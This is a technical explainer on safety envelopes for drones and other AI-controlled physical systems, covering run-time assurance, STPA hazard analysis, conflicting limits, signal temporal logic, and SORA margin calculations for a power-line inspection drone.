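# Safety envelopes for drones and other physical systems that use AI: how to define, enforce, validate and assure them

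## What a safety envelope is and why learned components need one

A safety envelope is a set of explicit limits within which a physical system, such as a drone, a car or a robot, must stay. Typical limits are a maximum height, a maximum speed, a minimum distance to people and a boundary on the map. A separate part of the system checks and enforces these limits, regardless of the steering component's output. This separation matters most when the steering depends on a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples are a neural network that recognises obstacles, a controller trained in simulation, or a language model that picks the next place to search. Engineers can rarely prove that a learned component will always choose well, so they use an envelope to try to prove the narrower claim that the system will stay within its limits even when the component chooses badly.

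### Possible, permitted and recoverable

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area, which is 20 metres away, and it can brake or turn at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It has not yet broken any limit, but it needs about 28 metres to stop, so neither the pilot nor the software can now prevent it from crossing the edge. A check that only tests whether the drone is inside the area will not detect the problem until the drone has crossed.

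Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, avoid this mistake by separating three sets of states, where a state is the position, speed and whatever else describes the system at one moment. The largest set contains every physically possible state. The second, inside it, contains the states that satisfy all the limits right now, and the drone is still in this set. The smallest contains only the states from which the system can keep satisfying the limits indefinitely, and the drone has already left it. Their examples of the same situation are a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, and a wingman who is just over the required 30 metres from the lead aircraft but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend out of the way. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states in the smallest set recoverable. Whether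 a state is recoverable depends on inertia, since a heavy or fast machine needs room before any correction takes effect.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on how the vehicle would recover. A drone that can only brake in front of a wall has fewer recoverable states than one that can brake or climb, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that the set of recoverable states is undefined until a controller is specified. The calculated set also depends on the model of the vehicle. If an engineer assumes a stopping distance of 28 metres but a tailwind lengthens it to 35, the calculated set is too large and the guarantee no longer holds.

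Writers use the word "envelope" for different sets among these. Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, use it for certified limits on what the system may do, such as geofences and separation distances. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), the envelope is a smaller region that a safe system never leaves once inside, which is close to the recoverable set. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, likewise mean the states that engineers know to be safe, and require any emergency manoeuvre that starts in that region to end in it. It is clearer to use "envelope" for everything the limits permit and "recoverable set" for the part of it from which the system can still recover.

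### Why the usual assurance breaks down

For ordinary safety-critical software, engineers write down what the program must do, review the code against those requirements, and test until they have evidence that the program meets each one. All three steps are harder with a learned component.

Rueß and Burton observe that machine learning does best on the tasks for which a concise specification is hard or impossible to write. Nobody has a complete definition, in terms of pixels, of what a cyclist looks like, so the training examples have to serve as the definition, even though they are only a sample. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from engineers in aerospace, rail and the car industry, points out that data determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions determine that of ordinary software. A code reviewer can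 therefore read every line of the program that runs a neural network without knowing whether the network will mistake a lorry for sky.

Testing works better, but not well enough. Delseny and colleagues explain that a trained function can differ from the intended one because the chosen family of functions contains no good match, the training set was unrepresentative, or the training procedure stopped at a solution that is only locally optimal. None of these leaves a bug that someone could find and fix. Some networks also change their output when an attacker alters a single pixel, so passing a test on one input is little evidence that a network will handle similar inputs correctly. Hobbs and colleagues note the strict target in commercial aviation, where a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only when its probability is one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would need about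 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, and strictly speaking, the count would have to restart after each new round of training.

Safety engineers also tend to duplicate computers so that if one fails, another takes over. But two copies of a network will make the same mistake on the same image, and two different networks may too if their training data had the same gaps. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives such shared faults as a reason to back up a learned component with a different kind of algorithm or sensor.

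### Moving the burden of proof

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to show how a system can safely use a program that nobody can verify. The system runs a fast, unverifiable sorting program but allows it only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any. It then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the system uses a slower program that has been proved correct. The output is always correct, and nobody has to verify the fast program, because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

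Steering commands are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a given command is the right one. Sha instead checks whether the resulting state would still lie in the region from which a simple, trusted controller can recover. The system rejects any command that might lead out of that region and accepts the rest. Sha calls this the Simplex architecture. The general term is now run-time assurance, which means monitoring a component that nobody has fully verified and overriding it before it causes harm.

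So engineers need to prove that the check detects trouble in time and that the simple controller can recover from every state in which it might have to take over, but not that the neural network flies well. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this proof does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This saves a lot of work when developers retrain a component every few months.

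However, the components that enforce the envelope still need to be assured. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the decision logic both run correctly in every control cycle, and the original Simplex design offers no protection against faults in either. A crash of the operating system they share with the neural network would stop all three. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting one chip into two isolated domains, one for the neural network and the other for sensing, monitoring and backup control. Run-time assurance also still requires a good main controller, because every recovery can fail and a drone that spends its flight braking at its geofence gets no work done.

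### From flight envelopes to a drone standard

The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where a flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads in which an aircraft can fly safely. The Boeing 777 shows how this idea became a rule for software. Sha describes its flight control system as having a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is flying the aircraft, it should stay within the region that the secondary controller can keep stable.

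Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented Simplex at the American Control Conference in 1998, and later designs such as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) build on that work. Nesti and colleagues write that its purpose was to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while the machine kept running. It was not created because of neural networks. Crenshaw's 2008 doctoral thesis, which Sha supervised, treats Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

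The unverified component can also be a person. From late 2014, some F-16 fighters carried Auto GCAS, a system that detects an imminent crash into the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

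A year later, in 2017, ASTM, which publishes technical standards for industry, issued one specifically for drones, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*. It is for manufacturers who have to convince an aviation authority that a drone with complex software is safe enough. It proposes run-time assurance instead of conventional verification for such software, citing the difficulty of producing requirements, traceability and test cases and of ruling out unintended functions. It still expects the manufacturer to design and test the complex software properly, and it treats repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the software is not working as it should. ASTM now lists the 2017 edition as historical, but researchers still use the approach. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich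 and colleagues, October 2026) used Simplex to shield a mobile robot's controller that had learned by imitating examples, and the robot stayed safe despite injected faults. The paper also notes that the certified recovery region of the backup controller limits what the learned controller can do.

### Four things that share the name

People now use "envelope" for limits on physical state, operating conditions, the inputs of a learned component, and decisions. Limits on physical state are the oldest kind and the easiest to check. For example, the envelope Nesti and colleagues gave their experimental rover can limit its top speed, where it goes and how close it gets to obstacles.

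Bounds on operating conditions describe the system's operational design domain, which is the weather, light, terrain, traffic and equipment that engineers designed it for. A drone can leave that domain while hovering if the wind picks up or dusk falls. Steering can't restore the original conditions, so the drone has to land or return home.

Drawing a boundary around what a learned component can handle is harder, because the same error can be harmless in one situation and fatal in another. If a vision network places a car two metres too far away, the error matters little at walking pace but a great deal on a motorway. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) therefore searches situations and component behaviours together, and assigns each combination a probability of being safe instead of drawing a clear line.

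A drone can respect every limit on height, speed and distance and still make a bad decision, such as searching the wrong valley for a lost hiker. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) told a language model that a missing cyclist had been riding a red bike, then asked whether a damaged blue and black bicycle was relevant. The model answered yes to one query and no to another. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues propose a "cognition envelope", an external check on whether the evidence supports a decision and whether the decision is worth the resources it would take. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds a similar gap in cars, where run-time assurance mostly guards against collisions and leaving the drivable area, and seldom against a command that makes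 the rest of the journey infeasible.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues say that safety envelopes have a mature body of standards and that cognition envelopes have nothing comparable. Rueß and Burton, however, write that engineers still know very little about how to construct safety envelopes systematically. Both can be right, because some envelopes are easier to define than others. A fence, a ceiling and a speed limit for a drone over open fields are easy to write down, but a safe distance for a car in mixed traffic changes with the road surface, the speed and what other road users are doing.

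### What an envelope can catch

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, helps identify which hazards a safety envelope can address. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), these come from incomplete requirements and technical limitations that become dangerous under some triggering condition. The standard divides situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the engineer's task as identifying unknown unsafe situations, which makes them known, and then mitigating them, which makes them safe. For learned components, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) classes inputs unlike the training data as unknown unsafe, and conditions outside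 the operational design domain as known unsafe. The size of each group represents the number of situations in it, not their risk, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out, so a small group of unknown situations may still hold much of the danger.

Engineers write limits to exclude known unsafe situations, those in which someone has identified a hazard. If they permit only what they know to be safe, they will also forbid many unknown safe situations.

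An envelope can cover unknown unsafe situations, provided that their effects would break a limit that somebody has written and that a sensor can measure. For example, if an unforeseen pattern of shadows leads a vision network to command a dive, a minimum-height limit still stops the dive, because its enforcement does not depend on the reason for the command. The envelope does not cover a thin wire that is on no map and that no sensor picks up. Rueß and Burton recall a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which resulted from a rare combination of a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. A minimum distance to obstacles is an obvious limit for that car, but it would have helped only if some sensor had registered the truck as an obstacle.

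### The working parts

An envelope for the drone that was heading for the edge of its area needs five parts. The limits define what the drone must not do, which here is cross the edge. The margin is the distance, time or energy kept in reserve before a limit, here at least the 28 metres the drone needs to stop from 15 metres per second. The safety monitor compares the drone's state with the limits and margins during flight and decides whether the learned component may keep control. If it may not, the recovery function takes over with a simple, well-verified behaviour such as braking, hovering, returning or landing. The fifth part is the state estimate, the drone's own calculation of its position and speed, and the other four depend on it. If the estimated position is wrong by 10 metres, the drone can be 10 metres past the edge while the monitor still registers it as inside.

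## From hazards to written limits

A 6 kg drone with four rotors is inspecting a power line beside a road, flying at a height of 60 metres. A learned vision planner uses camera images to produce velocity commands, which set the drone's direction and speed. The operator needs a safety envelope that protects people on the road, but regulations do not supply one ready-made. Aniculaesei (2026), in *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, finds that European drone rules set conditions for approving an operation but do not prescribe how to develop and verify the aircraft's systems and software. Engineers have to derive those requirements themselves, starting from the harm they want to prevent.

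### Losses and hazards

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older methods mostly look for components that can fail and estimate how likely each failure is. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as specified. One example in the handbook is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

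The analysis begins with the losses that somebody finds unacceptable. For the inspection drone, these are injury to a person, damage to the line or other property, loss of the drone, and a failed inspection. The next step is to list the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that the designers can control and that will lead to a loss in the worst possible surroundings. For example, the designers can control whether the drone is above the road, but not whether a car is passing. A drone that loses all power at 60 metres hits the ground at up to 34 metres per second, ignoring air resistance, and the analyst assumes that a car is there even if the road is usually quiet.

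Four hazards cover most of this operation: the drone flies over the road, comes too close to a wire, pylon or tree, flies or descends out of control, or leaves the area where it has permission to fly. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. "Motor failure" does not belong on the list because it is a cause of a hazard, and neither does the word "unsafe", which the list is meant to define. The analyst then rewrites each hazard as a constraint, such as "the drone must not fly over the road", and adds what must happen if the drone breaks it.

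Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* for a planned flight test. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation, and run-time assurance would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence. One of their six hazards is an excessively aggressive manoeuvre. It comes from a requirement for Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system, that an automatic recovery must not harm the pilot or the aircraft. So the hazard list has to cover what the envelope's own recovery function might do as well as what the learned component might do.

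### How a velocity command becomes dangerous

The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram showing which parts command which others and what feedback each part receives. For the inspection drone, the pilot sends the mission by radio, the planner sends velocity commands to the flight controller, and the flight controller drives the motors. The safety monitor sits between the planner and the flight controller.

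According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when it should, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For example, the planner, which issues velocity commands, might not command a stop when a wire lies ahead, or might send the drone sideways towards the road. It might turn the drone away from a pylon too late, or keep it climbing after it has cleared the pylon.

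The analyst then has to explain why each case could happen. This is hard to work out from a neural network's code, so in *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) used experiments instead. They trained a simulated quadrotor by trial and error to deliver a package through a forest, divided the mission into phases, and added wind during the obstacle-avoidance phase. The drone succeeded in every run in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second, in 95% of runs at 4.5, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. They concluded that it was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those it had trained on.

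This is a good way to find out that wind matters, but a poor way to set the wind limit. One run in twenty still failed at the accepted wind speed. All 20 runs in still air succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. The drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres during those runs. Because a run can count as a success while breaching a limit, engineers need to measure the limited quantity itself, which here is the distance to the tree.

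The monitor's commands need the same four questions, because a protection can block an action that the pilots need. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. Its software prevented reverse thrust in the air, and continued to prevent it on the ground because the switches that sense weight on the wheels had not activated. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft forwards, and it hit an embankment.

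### Eight limits for one drone

Engineers write each limit as a measured quantity with a unit, and specify the source of the data, how long a breach may last, and how the system must respond. A computer can't enforce "keep a safe distance from the road" because no sensor measures safety. The values below are illustrative and don't yet include margins. The power line runs 40 metres from the near edge of the road, and the drone has permission to fly within 30 metres of the line on either side.

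| Limit | Permitted value | Data source | Time allowance | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | At most 30 m sideways from the line | Satellite receivers and inertial sensors | None | Brake, then fly back towards the line |
| Height | At most 80 m above the ground | Laser altimeter | 2 s | Descend to 70 m |
| Speed | At most 8 m/s over the ground | Satellite receivers and inertial sensors | 1 s | Slow to 5 m/s |
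| Obstacle distance | At least 5 m from any wire, pylon or tree | Laser scanner | None | Brake and back away |
| Battery reserve | Enough charge to return and land, plus 60 s of flight | Voltage and current sensors | 5 s | Return, or land on the nearest open ground if the charge will not last |
| Wind | At most 8 m/s | Estimate from the tilt needed to hold position | 10 s | Stop inspecting and return |
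| Radio link | Contact with the pilot | Time since the last message | 3 s | Hover for 15 s, then return |
| Position quality | Estimated error of at most 2 m | Disagreement between two satellite receivers | 1 s | Brake and hand over to the pilot |

The monitor checks the obstacle limit with a laser scanner because the planner already relies on the camera. If both relied on the camera, low sun could blind them at the same time.

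The time allowances reflect how quickly a breach becomes dangerous. A battery's voltage dips briefly whenever the motors draw a lot of current, and a drone that turned back at every dip would never finish an inspection. Similarly, a wingman can cross the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft quickly without trouble, but risks wear and loss of control if it lingers there. Hobbs and colleagues therefore made avoiding that air a "soft" constraint, which they would use to train the network but not strictly enforce in flight.

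Such a table leaves out some conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues restricted their drone to obstacles the same size as those in training. The restriction is sensible, but a monitor can enforce it only if it can measure each obstacle's size in flight.

### Assumptions and required integrity

Every row in the table depends on assumptions. The area limit relies on the map showing the road in the right place. The battery limit is based on a 6 kg drone, and a heavier camera would use up the charge sooner. The whole envelope relies on nobody walking under the line, because no limit covers people on foot.

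Hobbs and colleagues wrote out their assumptions in detail: flights would take place by day in good visibility, no other traffic would be close except an aircraft taking photographs, and the lead aircraft would fly a planned manoeuvre. If anything else happened, the human pilots would take control. They also assumed that the pilots or ground crew would notice when conditions were no longer as planned, and all the other assumptions depend on this one. The inspection drone has no pilot on board, so software must detect some of these changes. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a monitor under development that checks whether current conditions still match the operational design domain.

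Each limit also needs an integrity level, which is how dependable its enforcement has to be. This level depends on the worst loss the limit is meant to prevent. The area limit keeps the drone off the road, so it needs far stronger evidence than a limit that only keeps the photographs sharp. The position data used to enforce the area limit need the same integrity. Aviation and car standards define formal integrity levels, but Aniculaesei notes that international drone standards do not.

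### When two limits conflict

Eight limits make 28 pairs, and for each pair the engineer checks whether the drone could carry out both responses at once. For example, if the position estimate degrades, the drone should hand over to the pilot, but it can't if the radio link has also failed. The engineer has to add a response for that case, such as a slow vertical landing.

A harder conflict is between the battery limit and the area limit. Suppose a battery cell fails when the drone is 600 metres from its take-off point and 10 metres from the line, on the road side. It has enough charge left for 40 seconds of flight, and the descent takes 20 of them. The battery limit now requires it to land on the nearest open ground, which is the road, but the area limit forbids it to go there. Young trees cover the ground directly below. There is an empty field on the far side of the line, but its nearest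 clear part is 45 metres from the line, which is also outside the permitted area.

| Plan | Over the road? | Time needed | Obstacle limit | Distance outside the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to take-off point | No | 95 s | Kept | 0 m |
| Land on the road | Yes | 24 s | Kept | 10 m |
| Land in the trees | No | 20 s | Broken | 0 m |
| Land in the field | No | 27 s | Kept | 15 m |

Ranking the original limits does not help much, because the area limit covers two hazards with very different losses. Flying over the road could kill someone, whereas straying over an empty field breaks the terms of the permission. If the area limit comes first, the drone has to crash into the trees or run out of charge on the way home. If the battery limit comes first, it lands on the road. The engineer therefore splits the area limit in two and ranks the four resulting limits by how severe a loss each is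 meant to prevent: stay off the road, reach the ground before the charge runs out, keep clear of obstacles, stay inside the permitted area. The drone then rules out the road, the flight home and the trees, in that order, and lands in the field. Without the field, it would fly into the trees, which would probably wreck it but would spare anyone on the road.

Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. A lower-ranked limit counts only when the plans are equal on every limit above it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of order to a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. The car can't get past without leaving its lane. Since avoiding a collision ranks highest, the best plan leaves the lane without hitting anything and then returns to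 it.

The usual alternative is to give each breach a weight and add up the weights, but Halder and colleagues warn that suitable weights depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misinterpret. Suppose an engineer sets a penalty of 10 for landing on the road and 1 for every metre outside the area. The field scores 15 and the road 20, so the drone correctly picks the field. But if the clear part of the field were 10 metres further outside the area, the field would score 25 and the drone would land on the road.

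A weakness of a strict order is that a tiny breach of a high-ranking limit outweighs any breach of a lower one. Passing a branch at 4.9 metres instead of 5 would count as worse than flying a kilometre outside the area. Halder and colleagues divide the size of each breach into steps, mainly so that an ordinary optimisation program can handle the order. If the steps are coarse enough, such small differences would count as ties. The ranking also depends on the field being empty, so the operator should survey possible landing sites before the flight.

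The inspection ranks below every limit. Similarly, the planner in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* (2026) may relax the task's goals when no route satisfies all the requirements. NASA has tested priorities in flight, using a design that coordinates several monitors through "rules of behavior". The tests involved conflicts between following waypoints, respecting a geofence and avoiding a collision with the ground. A component called the Moral Compass gives control to the task with the highest priority, but NASA describes it as weighing the odds of safety, which suggests that the order is not entirely fixed.

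### From a sentence to a formula

A numerical limit can still be ambiguous. For example, "At most 80 metres, with an allowance of 2 seconds" does not specify whether the drone may go back above 80 metres straight after coming down. Signal temporal logic removes this ambiguity by defining exactly how a measured quantity must behave over time. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) traces it to Maler and Nickovic in 2004.

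The smallest building block is a quantity that must not fall below zero. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, the obstacle limit requires d − 5 ≥ 0. The operator G means "always", and F means "at some point", if necessary within a time window. The two limits then become:

Obstacle distance: G (d − 5 ≥ 0)

Height h, with its allowance: G F[0, 2 s] (80 − h ≥ 0)

The height formula means that whenever the drone is above 80 metres, it must descend to 80 metres or below within 2 seconds.

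A formula of this kind also yields a number, the robustness value, which measures how far the drone was from breaking the limit, or how badly it broke it. To calculate it, one works out the quantity at each moment, takes the smallest value for "always" and the largest for "at some point". Here is a short trace from the inspection drone:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
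| Obstacle distance d (m) | 9.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| d − 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Height h (m) | 78 | 79 | 81 | 82 | 79 | 77 |
| 80 − h | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The smallest value of d − 5 is −0.4, so the drone broke the obstacle limit by 0.4 metres. Without an allowance, the robustness of the height limit would be −2. With the allowance, the robustness is calculated from the largest value in each 2-second window. These values are 2, 1, 1 and 3 for the windows starting at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The smallest is 1, so the drone kept the height limit.

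The calculation shows a flaw in the table of limits. If the drone had climbed to 90 metres at the third second, the height limit would still have a robustness of 1, because only the best moment in each window counts. The engineer should therefore add a second ceiling, for example at 85 metres, that the drone must never exceed. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) contains another useful pattern, for a simplified F-16. Whenever the aircraft drops below 500 metres, it must climb to at least 700 within a set time and stay there for a set time. This rule forbids bobbing up and down around 500 metres, whereas the drone's formula allows the drone to bob around 80 metres indefinitely.

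It is easy to read too much into the robustness value. In *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a higher value means that a multi-rotor aircraft can tolerate larger disturbances without breaking its specification. But a drone 8 metres from a wire has a value of 3 whether it is hovering or flying straight at the wire at full speed, because the formula includes distance but not speed. Values for different limits also have different units, so 3 metres of height cannot be compared with 2 seconds of battery until they are on a common scale.

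The data also introduce errors. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (2026) calculates robustness from an estimated flight path, as any monitor must, so if the scanner can be wrong by half a metre, a value of −0.4 does not prove a breach. A value of exactly zero is inconclusive under the definition in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026). Measuring once a second is also far too infrequent for this drone, which can travel 8 metres between measurements.

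Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret specifications in signal temporal logic. The plain sentence is therefore worth keeping next to the formula, so that the pilot and the operator can check that the engineer has written down what they meant.

### Hazards nobody listed

The main objection is that an envelope covers only the hazards someone thought of. Senczyszyn and colleagues raise it about "shields", which override a learned component's unsafe actions. They say shields work for known hazards but less well for behaviour that nobody anticipated during design. In the inspection drone's case, a driver might look up at it, brake suddenly and cause a crash even though the drone stays within all eight of its limits.

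Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA helps analysts find many "unknown unknowns" early. They write that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios the older methods had found, and many more. This deserves some caution, since they are promoting their own method. They also call the four types of unsafe command provably complete. That may well be true, but it applies to the types of error, not to the situations in which a command is dangerous. An analyst can go through all four types for the planner and still never think of low sun or of drivers.

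*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) goes further and proposes a formal structure for the scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This should help them spot a missing scenario for a command already in the diagram. It will not help if the diagram leaves out the drivers, although STPA can include people, and a reviewer with road safety experience might well add them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which is a real obstacle for a small drone operator.

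Another reply is that a limit works whatever the cause of the breach, as when a minimum height stops an unforeseen dive. This is truer of detecting a breach than of responding to it. If the current in the power line disturbs the drone's compass and the drone drifts towards the road, the area limit detects the drift. But the drone needs an accurate heading to fly back towards the line, and a large enough compass error would send it further towards the road.

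Engineers can also forbid whatever they have not tested. The wind limit of Senczyszyn and colleagues works this way, and it can keep the drone on the ground in strong wind even if nobody understands why the network fails there. But this approach protects only against conditions that the engineers chose to vary and the drone can measure. In the same experiments, replacing one tree with a cluster of three lowered the success rate to 90% in still air, and no wind limit would prevent those failures. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases and that a simulation may not include every hazard of real flight.

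Hazard lists improve as projects build on each other. Hobbs and colleagues took three of their six hazards from earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, adapted one from Auto GCAS, and added two of their own. An operator who uses a learned planner to fly a drone along a roadside power line has fewer earlier studies to draw on and should expect to discover more of the hazards in flight.

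## How much margin to keep before a limit

Each of the inspection drone's eight limits still needs a margin, so that recovery begins early enough to keep the drone within the limit. A margin that is too large may leave the drone no room to do its job.

### Stopping distance

The drone from the opening example flies at 15 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The simplest margin is the distance it needs to stop:

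stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + position error

A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 9 metres if it starts to brake 0.6 seconds late. Braking to a stop then takes 3.75 seconds at an average of 7.5 metres per second, which adds 28.1 metres. If the position estimate can be wrong by 3 metres, the drone may be 3 metres closer to the edge than its software calculates. These distances add up to a margin of 40.1 metres.

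| Speed over the ground | Delay | Braking | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3 m | 3.1 m | 3 m | 9.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 6 m | 12.5 m | 3 m | 21.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 9 m | 28.1 m | 3 m | 40.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 12 m | 50 m | 3 m | 65 m |

The last row also applies to the same drone in a tailwind of 5 metres per second. It still moves through the air at 15 metres per second but approaches the edge at 20, a third faster, which increases its stopping distance by more than 60%. Even 65 metres may be too little, because the calculation uses the same braking as in still air. The drone has to tilt into the wind just to hover, which leaves less tilt for braking.

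To calculate a margin that is always enough, the engineer needs to use the longest delay, the weakest braking and the largest position error towards the edge, rather than averages. Braking is weakest when the drone is carrying its heaviest load and its battery is nearly empty. At 15 metres per second, a drop in braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared would add 9.4 metres to the stopping distance, while an extra 0.2 seconds of delay would add only 3 metres.

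Because the drone measures its speed in flight, a monitor can recalculate the margin several times a second and let the drone come much closer to the edge when it is flying slowly. A fixed margin has to be large enough for top speed in the strongest permitted tailwind.

The formula also assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed during the delay. But the envelope is meant for cases where the learned component misbehaves, and it may then be accelerating the drone towards the edge. If the drone accelerates at 4 metres per second squared for 0.6 seconds, it reaches 17.4 metres per second before it brakes, and the total rises from 40.1 to 50.6 metres. The 40.1-metre figure is safe only if something else enforces the speed limit.

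### Margins on a map

European aviation authorities use a similar calculation to decide how much space a drone operation needs. It is part of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted SORA version 2.5 in September 2025 and still describes it as the latest version in the June 2026 edition of its drone rules. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) contains the sizing formulas.

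SORA divides the space into zones. The drone normally flies in the flight geography. The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography, and a drone that enters this volume must return or land safely. Together the two zones form the operational volume. The limit is the outer edge of the contingency volume, and the margin is the width of that volume. A ground risk buffer surrounds the operational volume's footprint on the ground, and a drone that leaves the operational volume out of control should come down inside this buffer.

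For a multirotor drone that stops by braking, the width of the contingency volume is the sum of five distances. In the braking formula, V is the highest speed flown, g is the acceleration due to gravity and Θ is the steepest tilt.

| Component | Formula or default | With EASA's defaults | With the drone's own figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position error | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Position-holding error | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
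| Map error | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| Reaction distance | V × reaction time (1 s if a person reacts) | 15 m | 9 m |
| Braking distance | V² / (2 g tan Θ) | 11.5 m | 28.1 m |
| Width | | 33.5 m | 44.1 m |

The drone's own figures give 4 metres more than the earlier 40.1 metres because SORA adds the errors in position holding and in the map. The difference in braking is more serious. EASA's worked example uses a tilt of 45 degrees, equivalent to braking at 9.8 metres per second squared, for a drone whose motors can lift at least twice its weight. A drone that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared tilts by about 22 degrees. If its operator copied the example's angle, the contingency volume would be almost 17 metres too narrow. In a 5 metre per second tailwind, the width should be 69 metres, but the formula has no separate term for wind.

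EASA offers these calculations as illustrations and lets operators replace the defaults if they have evidence. Operators should check the arithmetic, because a sample form in the same annex shows a width of 34.5 metres when its listed inputs add up to 19.6 metres.

The vertical margin allows for altitude error, for the climb during the reaction time, and for a manoeuvre in which the drone converts all its forward speed into height. The manoeuvre adds V² / (2g), the height a ball would reach if thrown straight up at speed V. At 15 metres per second, the drone needs a margin of 1 + 6.3 + 11.5 = 18.8 metres. If the flight geography is 60 metres high, the operational volume is therefore 78.8 metres high.

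The ground risk buffer depends on that height and on how the flight ends. The simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the operational volume is high, plus half the width of the drone. For a drone 1 metre across, this gives 79.3 metres. An operator of a multirotor may instead calculate how far it travels while it falls with its motors off:

buffer = V × √(2 × height / g) + half the drone's width

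This gives 60.6 metres. With the contingency volume included, the drone needs about 105 metres of controlled or sparsely populated ground beyond its normal flight area.

In the power-line inspection, the drone may fly at up to 8 metres per second, up to 80 metres high and within 30 metres of the line. If it has the same delay, braking and width as the faster drone, its contingency volume takes up 19.8 of those 30 metres. The drone may then fly normally only within about 10 metres of the line, and the obstacle limit keeps it at least 5 metres from the wires. The ground risk buffer adds another 32.8 metres, extending to 63 metres from the line, so it covers the road, which begins at 40 metres.

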